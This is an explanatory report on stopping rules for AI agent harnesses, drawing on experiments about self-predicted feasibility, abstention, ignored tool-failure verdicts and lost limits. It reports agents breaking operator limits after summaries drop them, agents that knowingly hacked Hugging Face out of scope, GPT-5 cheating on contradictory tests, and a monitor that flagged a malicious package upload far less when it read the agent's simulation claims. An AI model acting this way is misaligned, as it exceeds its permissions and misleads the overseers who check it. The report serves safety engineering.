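On runs that failed, the models still answered "can finish" more than 70 per cent of the time after 60 per cent of the budget had been spent. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the budget. In the address migration, the last fifth is $6, less than the $7 reserve, so the harness would have ended the ordinary work before the model said it could not finish.

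Asking later doesn't reliably give a better answer either. Gemini's verdicts on Sokoban scored 22 points higher over the whole run than on the first turn, but Qwen's on SWE-bench scored 12.5 points lower.

### What stopping on the verdict would save

The verdicts still have some use. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each run at the first "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These totals hide large differences between environments:

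| Environment | Failed runs with a warning (all models) | Tokens saved on failed runs (range across models) | False warnings (all models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41 of 251 | 0–19% | 2 |
| Sokoban | 172 of 398 | 11–48% | 15 |
| SWE-bench | 44 of 125 | 7–51% | 0 |
| Warehouse | 293 of 320 | 42–91% | 545 |

Warehouse accounts for most of the warnings and 97 per cent of the false ones. It is also the least natural of the four, because the researchers created its failures by setting targets retroactively.

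The published false-warning rates, 2.2 to 6.6 per cent of checks, look too low. They should cover only runs that could succeed, but they are calculated from too many checks. Qwen solved about 9 of its 128 Sokoban puzzles, and its Sokoban runs averaged 11 turns, but its rate is calculated from 1,038 checks. In Warehouse, each model had 64 runs that met their targets, with ten checks each. GPT-5.2's 176 false warnings are therefore about 27 per cent of the checks on those runs, twice the published 13.8 per cent. At least 18 of the 64 runs must have had a false warning, and the harness would have ended all of those runs.

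None of the five models wrongly gave up on a run in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, but about two thirds of the failing runs drew no warning. The researchers checked only a sample of the turns in these long runs, so asking at every turn might have produced more warnings, both correct and false. The reported savings also don't count the compute used for asking. GPT-5.2 ran with hidden reasoning switched off and the other models ran with it set to low, so more reasoning might improve the answers but would use more compute.

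Training improved the model's verdicts much more than its cost ranges. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a simpler version of Sokoban. Training on examples of correct answers raised its share of correct verdicts from 25.5 to about 90 per cent on a test set split evenly between the two outcomes. Its ranges contained the real cost 10.5 per cent of the time before training and 47 per cent after a further round that rewarded good estimates. Teaching the model to give very wide ranges raised this above 90 per cent, but the midpoints of those ranges were typically off by about 170 per cent.

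The skill did not carry over well between tasks. A model trained on one task kept only 17 to 36 per cent of its score on another, so a developer who wants a trained estimator will probably need to train one for each kind of task. The same training did not work for coding, where the model's verdicts on SWE-bench were correct 29 per cent of the time.

### Confidence that falls on good runs too

A percentage chance of success might be more informative than a verdict. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run, a second agent built on the same model read the record so far and estimated the chance of success. It could look at the project's files but not run any code.

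| Model | Estimate at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

The agents' confidence estimates fell as the runs went on, in successful runs as well as failed ones, so the drop alone does not show that an agent had noticed it was failing. Opus's estimate dropped by an average of 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed runs. A rule that ended runs after a large drop in confidence would have stopped successful runs at least as readily as failing ones.

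To measure this, Kaddour and colleagues calculated the chance that a randomly chosen successful run had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Three quarters of the way through the runs, the figure was 0.53 for GPT, 0.52 for Opus and 0.64 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks per model, small differences between these scores mean little.

Estimates made before the run began scored 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Opus and 0.53 for Gemini, whose average estimate was 99 per cent. These estimates are too weak to use for deciding whether to start a run.

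Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked the working agent itself to estimate its chance of success after every tool call on 499 coding tasks. All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models' estimates rose during the run, whereas those in the other study, with Opus 4.5, fell. The models and tasks differed, but the way of asking probably matters too, because the second agent's instructions told it to look for signs of confusion. A threshold such as "stop below 30 per cent" therefore has no fixed meaning, and a developer who rewords the question has to set it again.

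The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they failed. Their estimates distinguished the two best in the early steps, and the difference then shrank. If this holds for other models, an early checkpoint would be more useful than a late one.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the fault lies in the models' estimates or in their decisions. They offered each model nine small coding contracts in turn, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and chose tasks that the model had an even chance of solving. The models accepted or declined roughly rationally given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. After several failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost no profit.

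Under the value rule for stopping, an agent that overestimates its chance of success will stop too late. In the earlier example of a $20 task, the agent should stop after 11 failed steps, having spent $5.50. If it estimates its chance on each step at twice the true figure, it will go on until the 19th failure and spend $9.50.

Developers can use past runs to correct estimates that are too high or too low overall. If only 35 per cent of runs rated at 70 per cent succeeded, the harness can convert a rating of 70 per cent to 35. This doesn't change the order of the runs, so it can't help when runs that will succeed and runs that will fail receive the same ratings.

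Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs may help more. When Kaddour and colleagues did this with finished repairs, the share of failed repairs that the agent gave at least a 70 per cent chance of success fell from 72 to 45 per cent. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line repair an 85 per cent chance, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25 per cent because it found that a later piece of code would still leave out the new field. The stricter review cost $0.52 instead of $0.23. It lowered all of GPT's ratings by about the same amount. Gemini and Opus seemed to separate good repairs from bad ones a little better with it, though the improvement could be chance.

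### Declining a task that should not go ahead

Agents should end some runs because of a problem they can already see, such as a broken tool, without having to predict failure. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change, which means the agent should decline the second task or ask about it. A model passes a pair only if it does the first task and declines the second, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Software checks whether the agent took the forbidden action, and another model judges its closing message.

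The pairs cover eight scenarios. The averages below come from the 17 models' published scores.

| Scenario | Example | When the reason appears | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient tools | No tool can write the requested file format | Before the work | 67% |
| Tool failure | A necessary tool always returns an error | During the work | 56% |
| Emerging risk | A danger comes to light partway through | During the work | 55% |
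| Missing detail | "Send the patient's record", with no patient named | Before | 51% |
| Ambiguous request | "Clean up my Gmail" | Before | 39% |
| High stakes | Posting salary details to the whole company | Before | 36% |
| Contradictory requirements | Conditions that cannot all be met | Before | 33% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says 2 pm, the calendar says 3 pm | During | 28% |

The best score was 59.5 per cent, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4. On average, the models did 81 per cent of the tasks they should have done and declined 59 per cent of those they should have declined. Opus was the only model that was better at declining than at acting. Later Claude and Gemini models declined more accurately than earlier ones, but later models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at declining.

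The models often had the information they needed to stop. In the scenarios where the reason to stop appears during the work, 74 per cent of the failures came after a tool result had shown it. Some models described the problem before going on, so they had noticed it but did not obey the stopping rule.

Two kinds of failure would mislead a harness that reads only the agent's final message. In 18 per cent of the runs that should have ended in a refusal, the agent did not take the forbidden action but never said that anything was wrong. In 2.6 per cent, it said it was declining but had already acted or, in a few cases, delivered the report it should have withheld. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

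The result of a single run also depends partly on chance. When Liu and colleagues ran the tasks three times, the result changed between runs on 16 per cent of the should-decline tasks for GPT-5.5 and 37 per cent for Kimi K2.5. The harness also matters. Opus 4.7 declined correctly 79 per cent of the time in Anthropic's kit and 92 per cent in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, where it also completed fewer of the tasks it should have done. The company serving the model also changed, so the harness may not explain all of the difference.

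These tasks are short, and the researchers planted every problem before the run began. The results may not carry over to an agent whose data is changed by someone else hours into a run.

AgentAbstain does not record how long an agent takes to stop after the reason to stop appears. *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) examines this. According to Liu and colleagues, it adapts existing tests of online shopping, command-line work and question answering so that some tasks are impossible, for example because the product does not exist or the computer lacks a program the task needs. It then measures whether agents stop promptly, late or not at all. An agent that searches forty pages for a product that was never on sale has wasted most of its budget, even if it then correctly reports that it can't find the product.

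### What a checkpoint can take from the agent

If an agent says at a checkpoint that its task is impossible, that is a good reason to end a coding run, or at least pause it, but "can finish" should not count as evidence that the run is healthy. In work that resembles Warehouse, where false warnings were common, pausing is safer than ending the run because a person can overrule the agent. The harness can also usefully ask the agent at the start whether any information or tool is missing. The scores for those two scenarios are among the better ones, but they are too low for this to be the only check.

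The harness should work out the remaining cost itself. In Warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models' forecasts with a straight-line calculation that multiplies the average cost per turn so far by the total number of turns. The models forecast storage space better than the calculation did, but the calculation was often as good at forecasting spending. This method works only when the length of the task is known, as it is for the migration. If 300 of the 400 batches have cost $6, the last 100 should cost about $2. For tasks of unknown length, such as repairing a fault, the developer can base the estimate on the costs of earlier runs.

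The models did worst when the evidence conflicted, so those cases most need a check that doesn't rely on the agent's own judgment. In the migration, the comparison script finds shortened addresses whether or not the agent thinks the copy went well. The harness can also count repeated tool errors and check the action log for anything the final message leaves out.

Developers can repeat the replay test on recordings of their own agent without using a live system. The test measures how many failing runs and how many successful runs trigger a warning. Finding no false warnings in a small sample is weak evidence that they are rare. Gemini had none in its 44 successful runs on SWE-bench, but the true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent of successful runs.

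## Do agents stop when the rule says stop?

Some agents notice that a run is going badly and carry on anyway, as some models did in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Better forecasts would not fix this, because the agent already has the information it needs to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied this by breaking an agent's search tool and recording the agent's opinion of each result separately from its next action.

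### A search tool that stops working

The agents answered questions from HotpotQA, a public collection in which each answer depends on two linked facts. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts. An agent could search for a page, look up a keyword on the current page, or finish with an answer. It could take up to eight actions, including the final answer, which is enough to succeed after several failed searches.

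When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from a different question. Each agent worked with six versions of the tool. One always worked, one always failed, three failed on the first one, two or three uses and then recovered, and the last worked twice and then failed permanently. No simple habit does well with all six. An agent that stops using the tool after one bad result misses the answers a recovering tool would have found, while an agent that never stops uses its whole budget on a tool that never recovers.

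In this experiment, stopping means giving up on the tool and answering from memory. That is milder than a safe stop, and it may even earn a point.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model, in the copy, to judge the result in one word, as useful or useless. They then discarded the copy, so the question could not affect the run. The open models (those whose weights anyone can download) also commented on the results in their ordinary reasoning, and these comments matched the verdicts 87 to 96 per cent of the time.

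### Telling evidence from the clock

An agent that answers late in a failing run may have counted the bad results, or it may answer late whatever the results. When the tool fails from the start, the number of bad results equals the number of steps, so the two explanations predict the same behavior.

Zhang and colleagues distinguished the two stopping rules by comparing different runs at the same step. For example, an agent might label all five results useless in one run but only the second useful in another. An agent that stops after five useless results in a row would answer in the first run and continue in the second, whereas one that stops after a set number of steps would do the same thing in both.

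Their measure, the time-matched contrast, is the chance of answering in the first kind of run minus the chance in the second, pooled over decisions made after three to six results. A positive score means that stopping followed the streak of bad results. A score of zero suggests that the agent stopped because of a clock or a deadline, and a negative score means that it was more likely to answer if it had found something useful earlier.

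A rule of stopping after five bad results can't score 1, because it never applies after only three or four. A simulated agent that followed this rule scored 0.38. The researchers' original measure compared answering after four or five failures with answering after one or two. It gave 0.50 to a simulated agent that always answered at its sixth action, whatever it had found, so it would have counted stopping at a fixed step as judgement.

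### Right verdicts, wrong actions

On a dead tool, every model whose verdicts the researchers recorded labelled 97 to 100 per cent of the results useless. Most could also recognise useful results. Four of the five models checked for this labelled a paragraph with a needed fact useful 77 to 98 per cent of the time when they first saw it, while Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57 per cent of the time.

Few agents then acted on these judgments. The table counts questions where the tool was not working and the agent had called five results in a row useless.

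| Agent | Questions with five useless verdicts in a row | Questions the agent then answered unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 (under 1%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 (under 1%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 (7%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 (under 1%) |
| Search-R1 | 165 | 29 (18%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65 | up to 36 (55%) |

The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, so the first three are small. The figures for the two Claude models are less direct because the researchers took the verdicts from a second set of runs on the same questions. Search-R1 is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to search. It labelled 89 per cent of results useless even when the tool worked, so its verdicts are not very informative.

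Carrying on did not improve the agents' results. When the harness made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer after the fifth useless result, the model got 114 of the 284 questions right. The three small models succeeded 15 to 17 per cent of the time when they answered at that point. When they continued, they succeeded at most 7 per cent of the time and used about two and a half more tool calls.

Optimism about the next search can explain the behaviour of at most one of the three small models. Zhang and colleagues asked each model, again in a copy of the conversation, to estimate its chances of success if it continued and if it answered at once. Qwen3-8B overrated its chances if it continued, much as the models in Lin and colleagues' tests kept predicting that runs that were going to fail would finish. Qwen2.5-7B overrated its chances if it answered at once, yet it usually continued. It answered at only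 267 of the 2,443 points where its own estimates favoured answering. Llama-3.1-8B answered at 32 of 595 such points.

### What changes when the instructions say more

The basic instructions did not mention the eight-action limit or the fact that an unanswered question would count as wrong. An agent with those instructions had no strong reason to hurry, so the researchers tried adding the missing information in several ways:

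- Permission: the agent may answer from its own knowledge.
- Budget: permission, plus the limit of eight actions, a count of the actions left and a warning that no answer counts as wrong.
- Price: the budget instructions, plus a cost of 0.05 points per search against 1 point for a correct answer.
- Stated rule: permission, plus an instruction to stop searching and answer after five useless results in a row.
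- Running count: the harness writes the agent's latest verdict and the number of useless results in a row into the conversation, then asks the agent to weigh continuing against answering.
- Enforced rule: after five useless verdicts in a row, the harness removes the search tools and tells the agent to answer.

The table gives the time-matched contrast for the four open models.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
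|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Price | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Stated rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Running count | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not run |
| Enforced rule | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Permission to stop hardly affected Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With permission, Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, whether the tool was good or bad. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55 per cent of questions before seeing any real result.

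The stated budget did make the small models answer, but mostly on the last allowed action. On a dead tool, 51 to 79 per cent of their answers came on the eighth action. When the researchers doubled the limit to sixteen, the typical answer moved to the sixteenth action. Qwen2.5-7B's average number of tool calls rose from 6.8 to 13.4, but its success rate on the dead tool stayed at 9 per cent. Qwen3-32B answered earlier, usually around the sixth action under the first limit and the seventh under the second, but it also made 46 per cent more calls under the higher limit for no gain.

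This qualifies the earlier advice to show agents how many turns they have left. A visible count can help an agent finish within a tight limit, but with a loose limit, a weak model may simply learn from it how long it can go on.

The stated rule is the closest thing in the experiment to a pilot's written minimum. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it in part, with contrasts about a quarter of those under the enforced rule. The other two models answered early regardless of what they had found. Claude Haiku 4.5, on 200 questions, did better with the stated rule than without it. It answered on 56 per cent of dead-tool questions, and its success rate across the six versions of the tool rose by about 4 percentage points, which was still 5 points below its rate under the enforced rule.

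Showing the agents the running count did not help either, even though they no longer had to remember anything. Qwen2.5-7B got more answers right with the count than under the enforced rule (36 against 24 per cent), but only because it gave up early on both good and bad tools.

One result favours instructions over enforcement. With a price on each search, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered nearly every dead-tool question and beat the enforced rule by about 5 points, even though its stops didn't follow the evidence. The researchers had improved how they read the model's output before those runs, which gave the price some advantage. A price might still be enough for a developer who cares only about correct answers on short questions, but it would be a poor basis for a rule that has to apply when a particular sign appears.

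### What the enforced rule adds

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the enforced rule had to score well on the contrast, because the harness itself carries out the behavior the contrast measures. It is more useful to know whether the rule improved the answers and whether stopping still depended on the size of the budget.

The rule raised the success rate across the six versions of the tool by 2.6 to 9.7 points in the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. With the budget doubled, the open models still typically answered at the sixth action on a dead tool, except Qwen2.5-7B, which often gave up after one bad result even without the rule. On tools that worked or recovered, the researchers could rule out a loss of more than 5 points in 18 of 20 comparisons.

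Stopping sooner, for whatever reason, could account for part of any gain. To check, the researchers replaced the three small models' verdicts with random ones, keeping "useless" equally frequent. The real verdicts did 1.1 to 2.9 points better, so their timing carried some information, but not much.

A crude check did about as well as the model's own judgments. It labelled a result useless if the start of the text contained fewer than a quarter of the question's main words. In this setting, the harness could have applied the rule without the agent's judgment.

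Where no such check exists, the harness can often find the verdict in the agent's written reasoning. A simple keyword reader did this for three of the open models and kept their success within a point of the original rule. It avoided the three to five extra questions per task that the first version needed. It didn't work for Qwen2.5-7B, which seldom wrote down a verdict.

The threshold matters more than these details. The researchers set it at five failures after trials on 100 questions with tools that recovered after at most three. When they later tested a tool that recovered after exactly five, the rule caused false stops, ending the search just before it would have worked. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41 to 20 per cent, and Qwen3-32B's from 43 to 29 per cent.

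The rule raised Qwen3-8B's success by 14.6 points on a dead tool and lowered it by 21.3 points on a tool that recovered after five failures. If those were the only two cases, the rule would raise overall success when dead tools were more than about one and a half times as common as late recoveries (21.3 / 14.6 = 1.46). For Qwen3-32B, which gained 24.0 points and lost 13.7, dead tools would need to be only 0.57 times as common. Neither ratio accounts for the searches that the rule saves. A developer could estimate the ratio for a real tool from a log of how long its faults usually last.

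### How far the result carries

The main result held up in the same setting when Zhang and colleagues repeated the main tests on 300 new questions, using a measure they had fixed in advance. The gap also remained when they replaced the irrelevant paragraphs with on-topic ones that did not contain the answer. With these paragraphs, the verdicts were less accurate, and the open models answered 2 to 23 per cent of questions after five useless results.

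The main reason to doubt that the result is general is that larger and newer models may behave differently. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without added instructions. It answered 69 of 100 questions on a dead tool, and it was more likely to answer after a longer failure than after a shorter one at the same step. But it still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule applied. The rule raised its success on the dead tool from 40 to 51 per cent, but the gain over all six versions was too small to distinguish from chance. With only one frontier model and 100 questions, this could be the start of a trend or specific to that model.

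Hidden reasoning made Qwen3-32B quicker to stop but no better at choosing when. With its reasoning mode on, the model answered 97 per cent of dead-tool questions, up from 11 per cent, but it also answered before seeing a real result on 47 per cent of questions where the tool would have recovered after two failures.

The test is also narrow in ways that matter for long tasks. The faults were artificial, the runs lasted eight or sixteen actions, and the agents could always fall back on memory. A coding agent that has spent two hours trying the same failing repair faces a different choice, because it may gain nothing by stopping.

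Offering the agent an alternative helped the two larger Qwen models. The researchers added a slower, more expensive backup search that always worked. Qwen3-8B had switched to it by the fourth action on 73 per cent of dead-tool questions, and Qwen3-32B on 95 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B did so on only 17 per cent. In another experiment, which Bouke cites, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time on programming tasks whose tests contradicted their instructions, but only 9 per cent when it could flag the task for a person. Bouke points out that the published totals can't show whether the model stopped more often or simply became less inclined to cheat. In either case, a developer who wants agents to leave a failing approach should give them an alternative, as a chart gives a pilot a missed-approach route.

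### More money after a loss

People sometimes continue with a project because of what they have already put into it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and the organisational researcher Barry Staw documented it in 1976. Explanations include the money already spent, a feeling of responsibility for the original choice and the belief that the project is nearly finished. *CogBias* (2026) summarises a later account that adds a strong dislike of accepting a loss.

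*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tried Staw's experiment on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model played a financial executive who gives $10 million of research money to one of two company divisions. It then learned how that division had done over five years and divided another $20 million between the two. In the original experiment, people gave the failing division the most when they had chosen it themselves.

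The model did the opposite, giving an average of $4.65 million after a failure to a division it had chosen and $5.18 million to one a predecessor had chosen. After a success, it gave about $14 million in both cases. When the model advised a vice-president who wanted to put more money into a failing division, it did not support the plan in any of 500 trials.

The effect appeared in two other settings. In one, two copies of the model discussed the second investment over three rounds of messages, always after a loss. When the copies were equals, Barkett and colleagues counted 249 of 251 decisions as escalation. When one copy decided and the other only advised, they counted 115 of 249. These counts may be unreliable, because the averages in the same results table are inconsistent. The table gives an average share for one division of 0.462 in one group, 0.992 in the other and 0.487 overall, but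 two groups of nearly equal size with those averages should give about 0.73 overall. The researchers also didn't test pairs after a success, so the experiment can't show that the loss itself caused the behaviour.

In the other setting, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years and whose stock options depended on it. The story added a divorce, a child's college fees and the risk of losing the job. The model gave the division an average of 69 per cent of $50 million. But the baseline was an even split, not the same story without the pressures. An executive with options in a division has a selfish reason to fund it, so the model may have been playing the part sensibly rather than chasing a loss.

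Earlier tests also suggest a weak effect in ordinary conditions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) scored 20 models of that year on 30 human biases, from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias. GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation of commitment. *CogBias* cites this work as finding that language models recommend continuing failing projects when someone mentions past spending, which is a strong reading of such a small score.

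The evidence gives little reason to expect a long-running agent to continue just because it has already spent money. There is more reason to be careful with roles and groups. If a developer tells an agent that it "owns" a project and must rescue it, or has two agents decide together whether to continue, the conditions are closer to those in which o4-mini escalated. The harness can avoid both by basing the decision on figures such as the cost of the remaining stages and the money left.

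### Limits that disappear from the history

Anthropic warns that a stated rule can also disappear when the harness summarises a long history. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when it does.

The tests simulated ordinary office and computing work, such as sorting a mailbox, arranging meetings or preparing a software release. The operator set limits on what the agent could do, and the agent could always finish the task, or stop safely, within those limits. In the release task, the limit was an order to stop, and the agent would violate it by publishing after receiving the order.

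The researchers varied three things independently:

- whether the instructions put the agent under pressure, for example with a deadline
- whether a summary replaced the full history and left out the limits
- whether the agent had a working tool for the forbidden action

The experiment ran five models through every combination of conditions, for 1,200 runs in all. When the forbidden tool was available, agents broke the limits in 55 per cent of runs if the summary had dropped those limits, and in about 9 per cent if the limits were still in view. There were no violations without the tool, because agents then had no way to break the limits. Pressure alone made little difference.

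In ten further kinds of task, agents broke the limits in 62 per cent of runs, and in none after the researchers restored the original text. Finally, the researchers tested whether summarising itself or the omission of the limits caused the violations. Agents broke the limits in 87 per cent of runs when the summary left them out and in none when it kept them.

These figures show what happens when a limit is lost, not how often this happens, because the researchers removed the limits on purpose. It is unsurprising that an agent breaks a rule it can no longer read. The more useful finding is that a summary is harmless if it keeps the limits, so a harness can keep summarising long histories as long as it copies each limit unchanged into the summary. The 9 per cent also matters because those agents had the full rule in front of them. A developer who needs a limit to hold every time should therefore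 also remove the tool or have the harness block the action.

### Stops in real incidents

Experiments with simulated tools do not settle how frontier agents behave in real systems. Bouke reviewed 22 published incidents and internal tests from January 2025 to September 2026 in which agents acted, or tried to act, outside their permission. According to the reports, the agent continued instead of stopping or asking for help in 13 of them. Five reports do not include this information.

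In the largest case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the independent investigation that Bouke quotes, the agents "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope". OpenAI attributed the incident to impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages between agents. As in the search experiment, the agents had the relevant fact and carried on, but here they were working around a limit, not just repeating a useless action.

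A collection of incidents tends to contain few agents that stopped in time, so 13 of 22 is not an estimate of how often agents ignore a reason to stop. Some agents did stop, such as Google's Gemini, which broke off all three of its intrusions during one evaluation once it recognised that the target was real.

In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 issued a command to abort its task, but the command had no effect because of a configuration error in the harness. The agent tried to give up seven more times. An enforced rule depends on the code that carries it out, so a developer should trigger a stop on purpose before live use and check that the run ends.

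### Pilots and agents compared

Pilots who land from an unstable approach also carry on past a known signal, but the causes only partly match.

| What keeps the agent going | Nearest reason among pilots | Likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict with no action | Seeing the deviation but not the danger | Outcome only |
| Overrating the chance of success | Low awareness of risk | Probably cause |
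| Two agents agreeing to continue | Nobody in the cockpit suggests a go-around | Outcome; cause unclear |
| Training that rewards only the result | Uneventful landings that make a breach seem normal | Possibly cause; untested |
| Limit missing from the summary | None | Outcome only |

Pilots who landed mostly thought they could manage the instability, so their decision fitted their view of the danger. But most of the agents in the search experiment kept going even though their verdicts were right, and in two of the three small models their own estimates of success also often favoured stopping.

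This difference affects the remedy. The automatic alerts that Blajev and Curtis recommend leave the decision to the crew, which may be enough for people who have underestimated the danger. In the search experiment, the harness likewise kept a running count, displayed it and let the agent decide, but this did not tie stopping to the evidence in any of the three models. With agents of this kind, a developer should let the software act on the count.

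The most similar reason agents and pilots fail to stop is that they overrate the chance of success. Qwen3-8B overestimated how much further searching would help, and pilots expect a fast approach to stabilize. Better information might help in both cases, although an agent's estimate comes from text the model generates and a pilot's comes from years of landings, most of which went well.

Those uneventful landings are one cause of drift among pilots, but the comparison with agents is more speculative here. An agent usually starts each run with no memory of the last, so it can't grow used to breaking a rule as a crew does. Training might have a similar effect if it rewards correct answers and ignores wasted searches. Search-R1 was trained with rewards of this kind, and it searched to the end of its budget on 45 per cent of dead-tool questions. But it answered about as many of these questions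 as Qwen2.5-7B did (53 against 52 per cent), so there is no sign that its training made it more persistent.

Unequal rank is part of the problem in the cockpit, but in the investment experiment the pair of equals escalated far more often than the pair in which one agent decided and the other advised. Rank therefore does not explain both cases, but they may share a lack of disagreement. Few of the pilots who landed recalled anyone suggesting a go-around, and two copies of one model may have little to disagree about. This is a guess, because Barkett and colleagues did not analyse the messages for disagreement.

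An agent can break a limit because it has lost it, which has no real counterpart among the pilots' reasons. Crews who broke the stability rule generally knew it, and the chart with the decision height stays in view throughout the approach. Training, debriefing and alerts all rely on the person still having the rule, so the harness first has to make sure that the agent still has it.

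## What makes a stopping rule checkable?

Software can enforce a stopping rule only if it can detect when the rule applies. In the search experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the harness could do this by counting useless results. An instruction such as "stop if you are not making progress" gives the harness nothing to count, so the agent has to decide what progress is and how long to wait for it.

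### Six tests

A developer can check a draft rule against six requirements:

- The rule uses one fixed unit, such as a tool call, a turn, a dollar or a minute.
- The harness can read the quantity without taking the agent's word for it.
- The developer has written the threshold before the run.
- The check gives a yes or a no, even when a reading is missing.
- The default action works, and the developer has tried it.
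- The log shows which limit ended the run, and separates "limit reached" from "failed".

"Stop after three attempts" is ambiguous because an attempt could be one command or a complete try at the task. "Stop when you are 90 per cent sure that the task is impossible" contains a number, but only the agent can report how sure it is.

An approach ban is checkable because it uses the reported visibility, but the rule at the decision height is only partly checkable because it relies on the pilot's own estimate. Some judgement is probably unavoidable there, since an instrument beside the runway can't measure the view from the cockpit. The developer of an AI agent can often avoid relying on judgement, because the agent's actions pass through the harness.

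The requirement about the agent's word matters because an agent's own account can mislead a checker. During a security exercise, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors, a model that flags dangerous actions, over the transcript, and it flagged about 1 per cent of the actions. When the researchers removed the agent's written reasoning and left only the instructions, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

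In another incident, the same monitor would probably have missed an attack by an internal research model if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. These are single transcripts, but they suggest that a monitor may raise an alarm because of what an agent writes but should never cancel one for that reason.

### Rewriting "stop if you are not making progress"

Suppose a developer gives an agent a vague instruction to repair a program that fails 40 tests (the figures here are invented). The developer can turn that instruction into a checkable rule in six steps.

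1. *Unit.* The harness already counts turns, so the rule becomes "stop after some number of turns without progress". A turn may contain several edits, but that matters little for a rule about wasted effort.
2. *Quantity.* Progress means the number of the 40 tests that pass. The harness runs its own copy of the tests, which the agent cannot edit, after every turn that changes a file.
3. *Threshold.* The developer replays 50 earlier runs that succeeded. A limit of 10 turns without progress would have stopped nine of them, and a limit of 15 would have stopped two. The developer accepts two false stops and writes down 15.
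4. *Yes or no.* An agent might repair two tests and break three, and call that progress. So the harness compares the count with the best so far, and only a new best resets the clock. A test counts as passing if it passes twice in a row, because some tests pass by luck. If the tests will not run at all, there is no new best.
5. *Default action.* The harness removes the editing tools, restores the version with the best count and gives the agent two turns from the reserve to write a handover. If the agent writes none, the harness saves the list of passing tests itself.
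6. *Log.* The harness records "no new best in 15 turns", the turn number and the final count. A turn cap, a dollar cap, a crash and an agent that declares the task infeasible each have their own label.

Suppose the agent has 31 repaired tests passing at turn 44. At turn 52 it repairs two more but breaks three, which leaves 30. After turn 59 the harness ends ordinary work and restores the version from turn 44. A log that recorded only "failed" would omit the 31 repairs and the reason the work ended.

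The new rule still needs a turn cap. The count can rise 40 times, and each rise could take 15 turns, so the rule alone would allow 600 turns. The rule would also stop an agent that needs 20 turns of restructuring before any test can pass.

### What a monitor that only halts can enforce

The vague instruction has a flaw that better wording alone would not fix. Schneider explained this flaw in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), where he studied monitors that watch a program one step at a time and terminate it when the next step would break a rule. A harness with caps and blocks controls an agent in much the same way.

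Such a monitor knows only what has happened so far in this run. It follows that a rule it can enforce must have three features:

- The rule judges each run alone, without reference to other runs the program might have produced.
- If the run so far is unacceptable, no later step can make it acceptable, since the run might end at any moment.
- A run that breaks the rule does so at a definite step.

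Rules with all three features are "safety properties", which state that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, a rule is a safety property if every run σ that breaks it has some step i such that every run starting with σ[..i], the first i steps of σ, also breaks it.

"The agent eventually repairs the program" is not a safety property, because after any number of failed turns the next one might succeed, so the monitor can never know that the rule is broken. "Stop if you are not making progress" likewise gives the harness no definite point at which to act, but the limit of 15 turns does. Schneider makes the same change to a rule about access to a shared resource, replacing "nobody waits for ever" with "nobody waits more than N steps", so that any violation occurs at a definite step.

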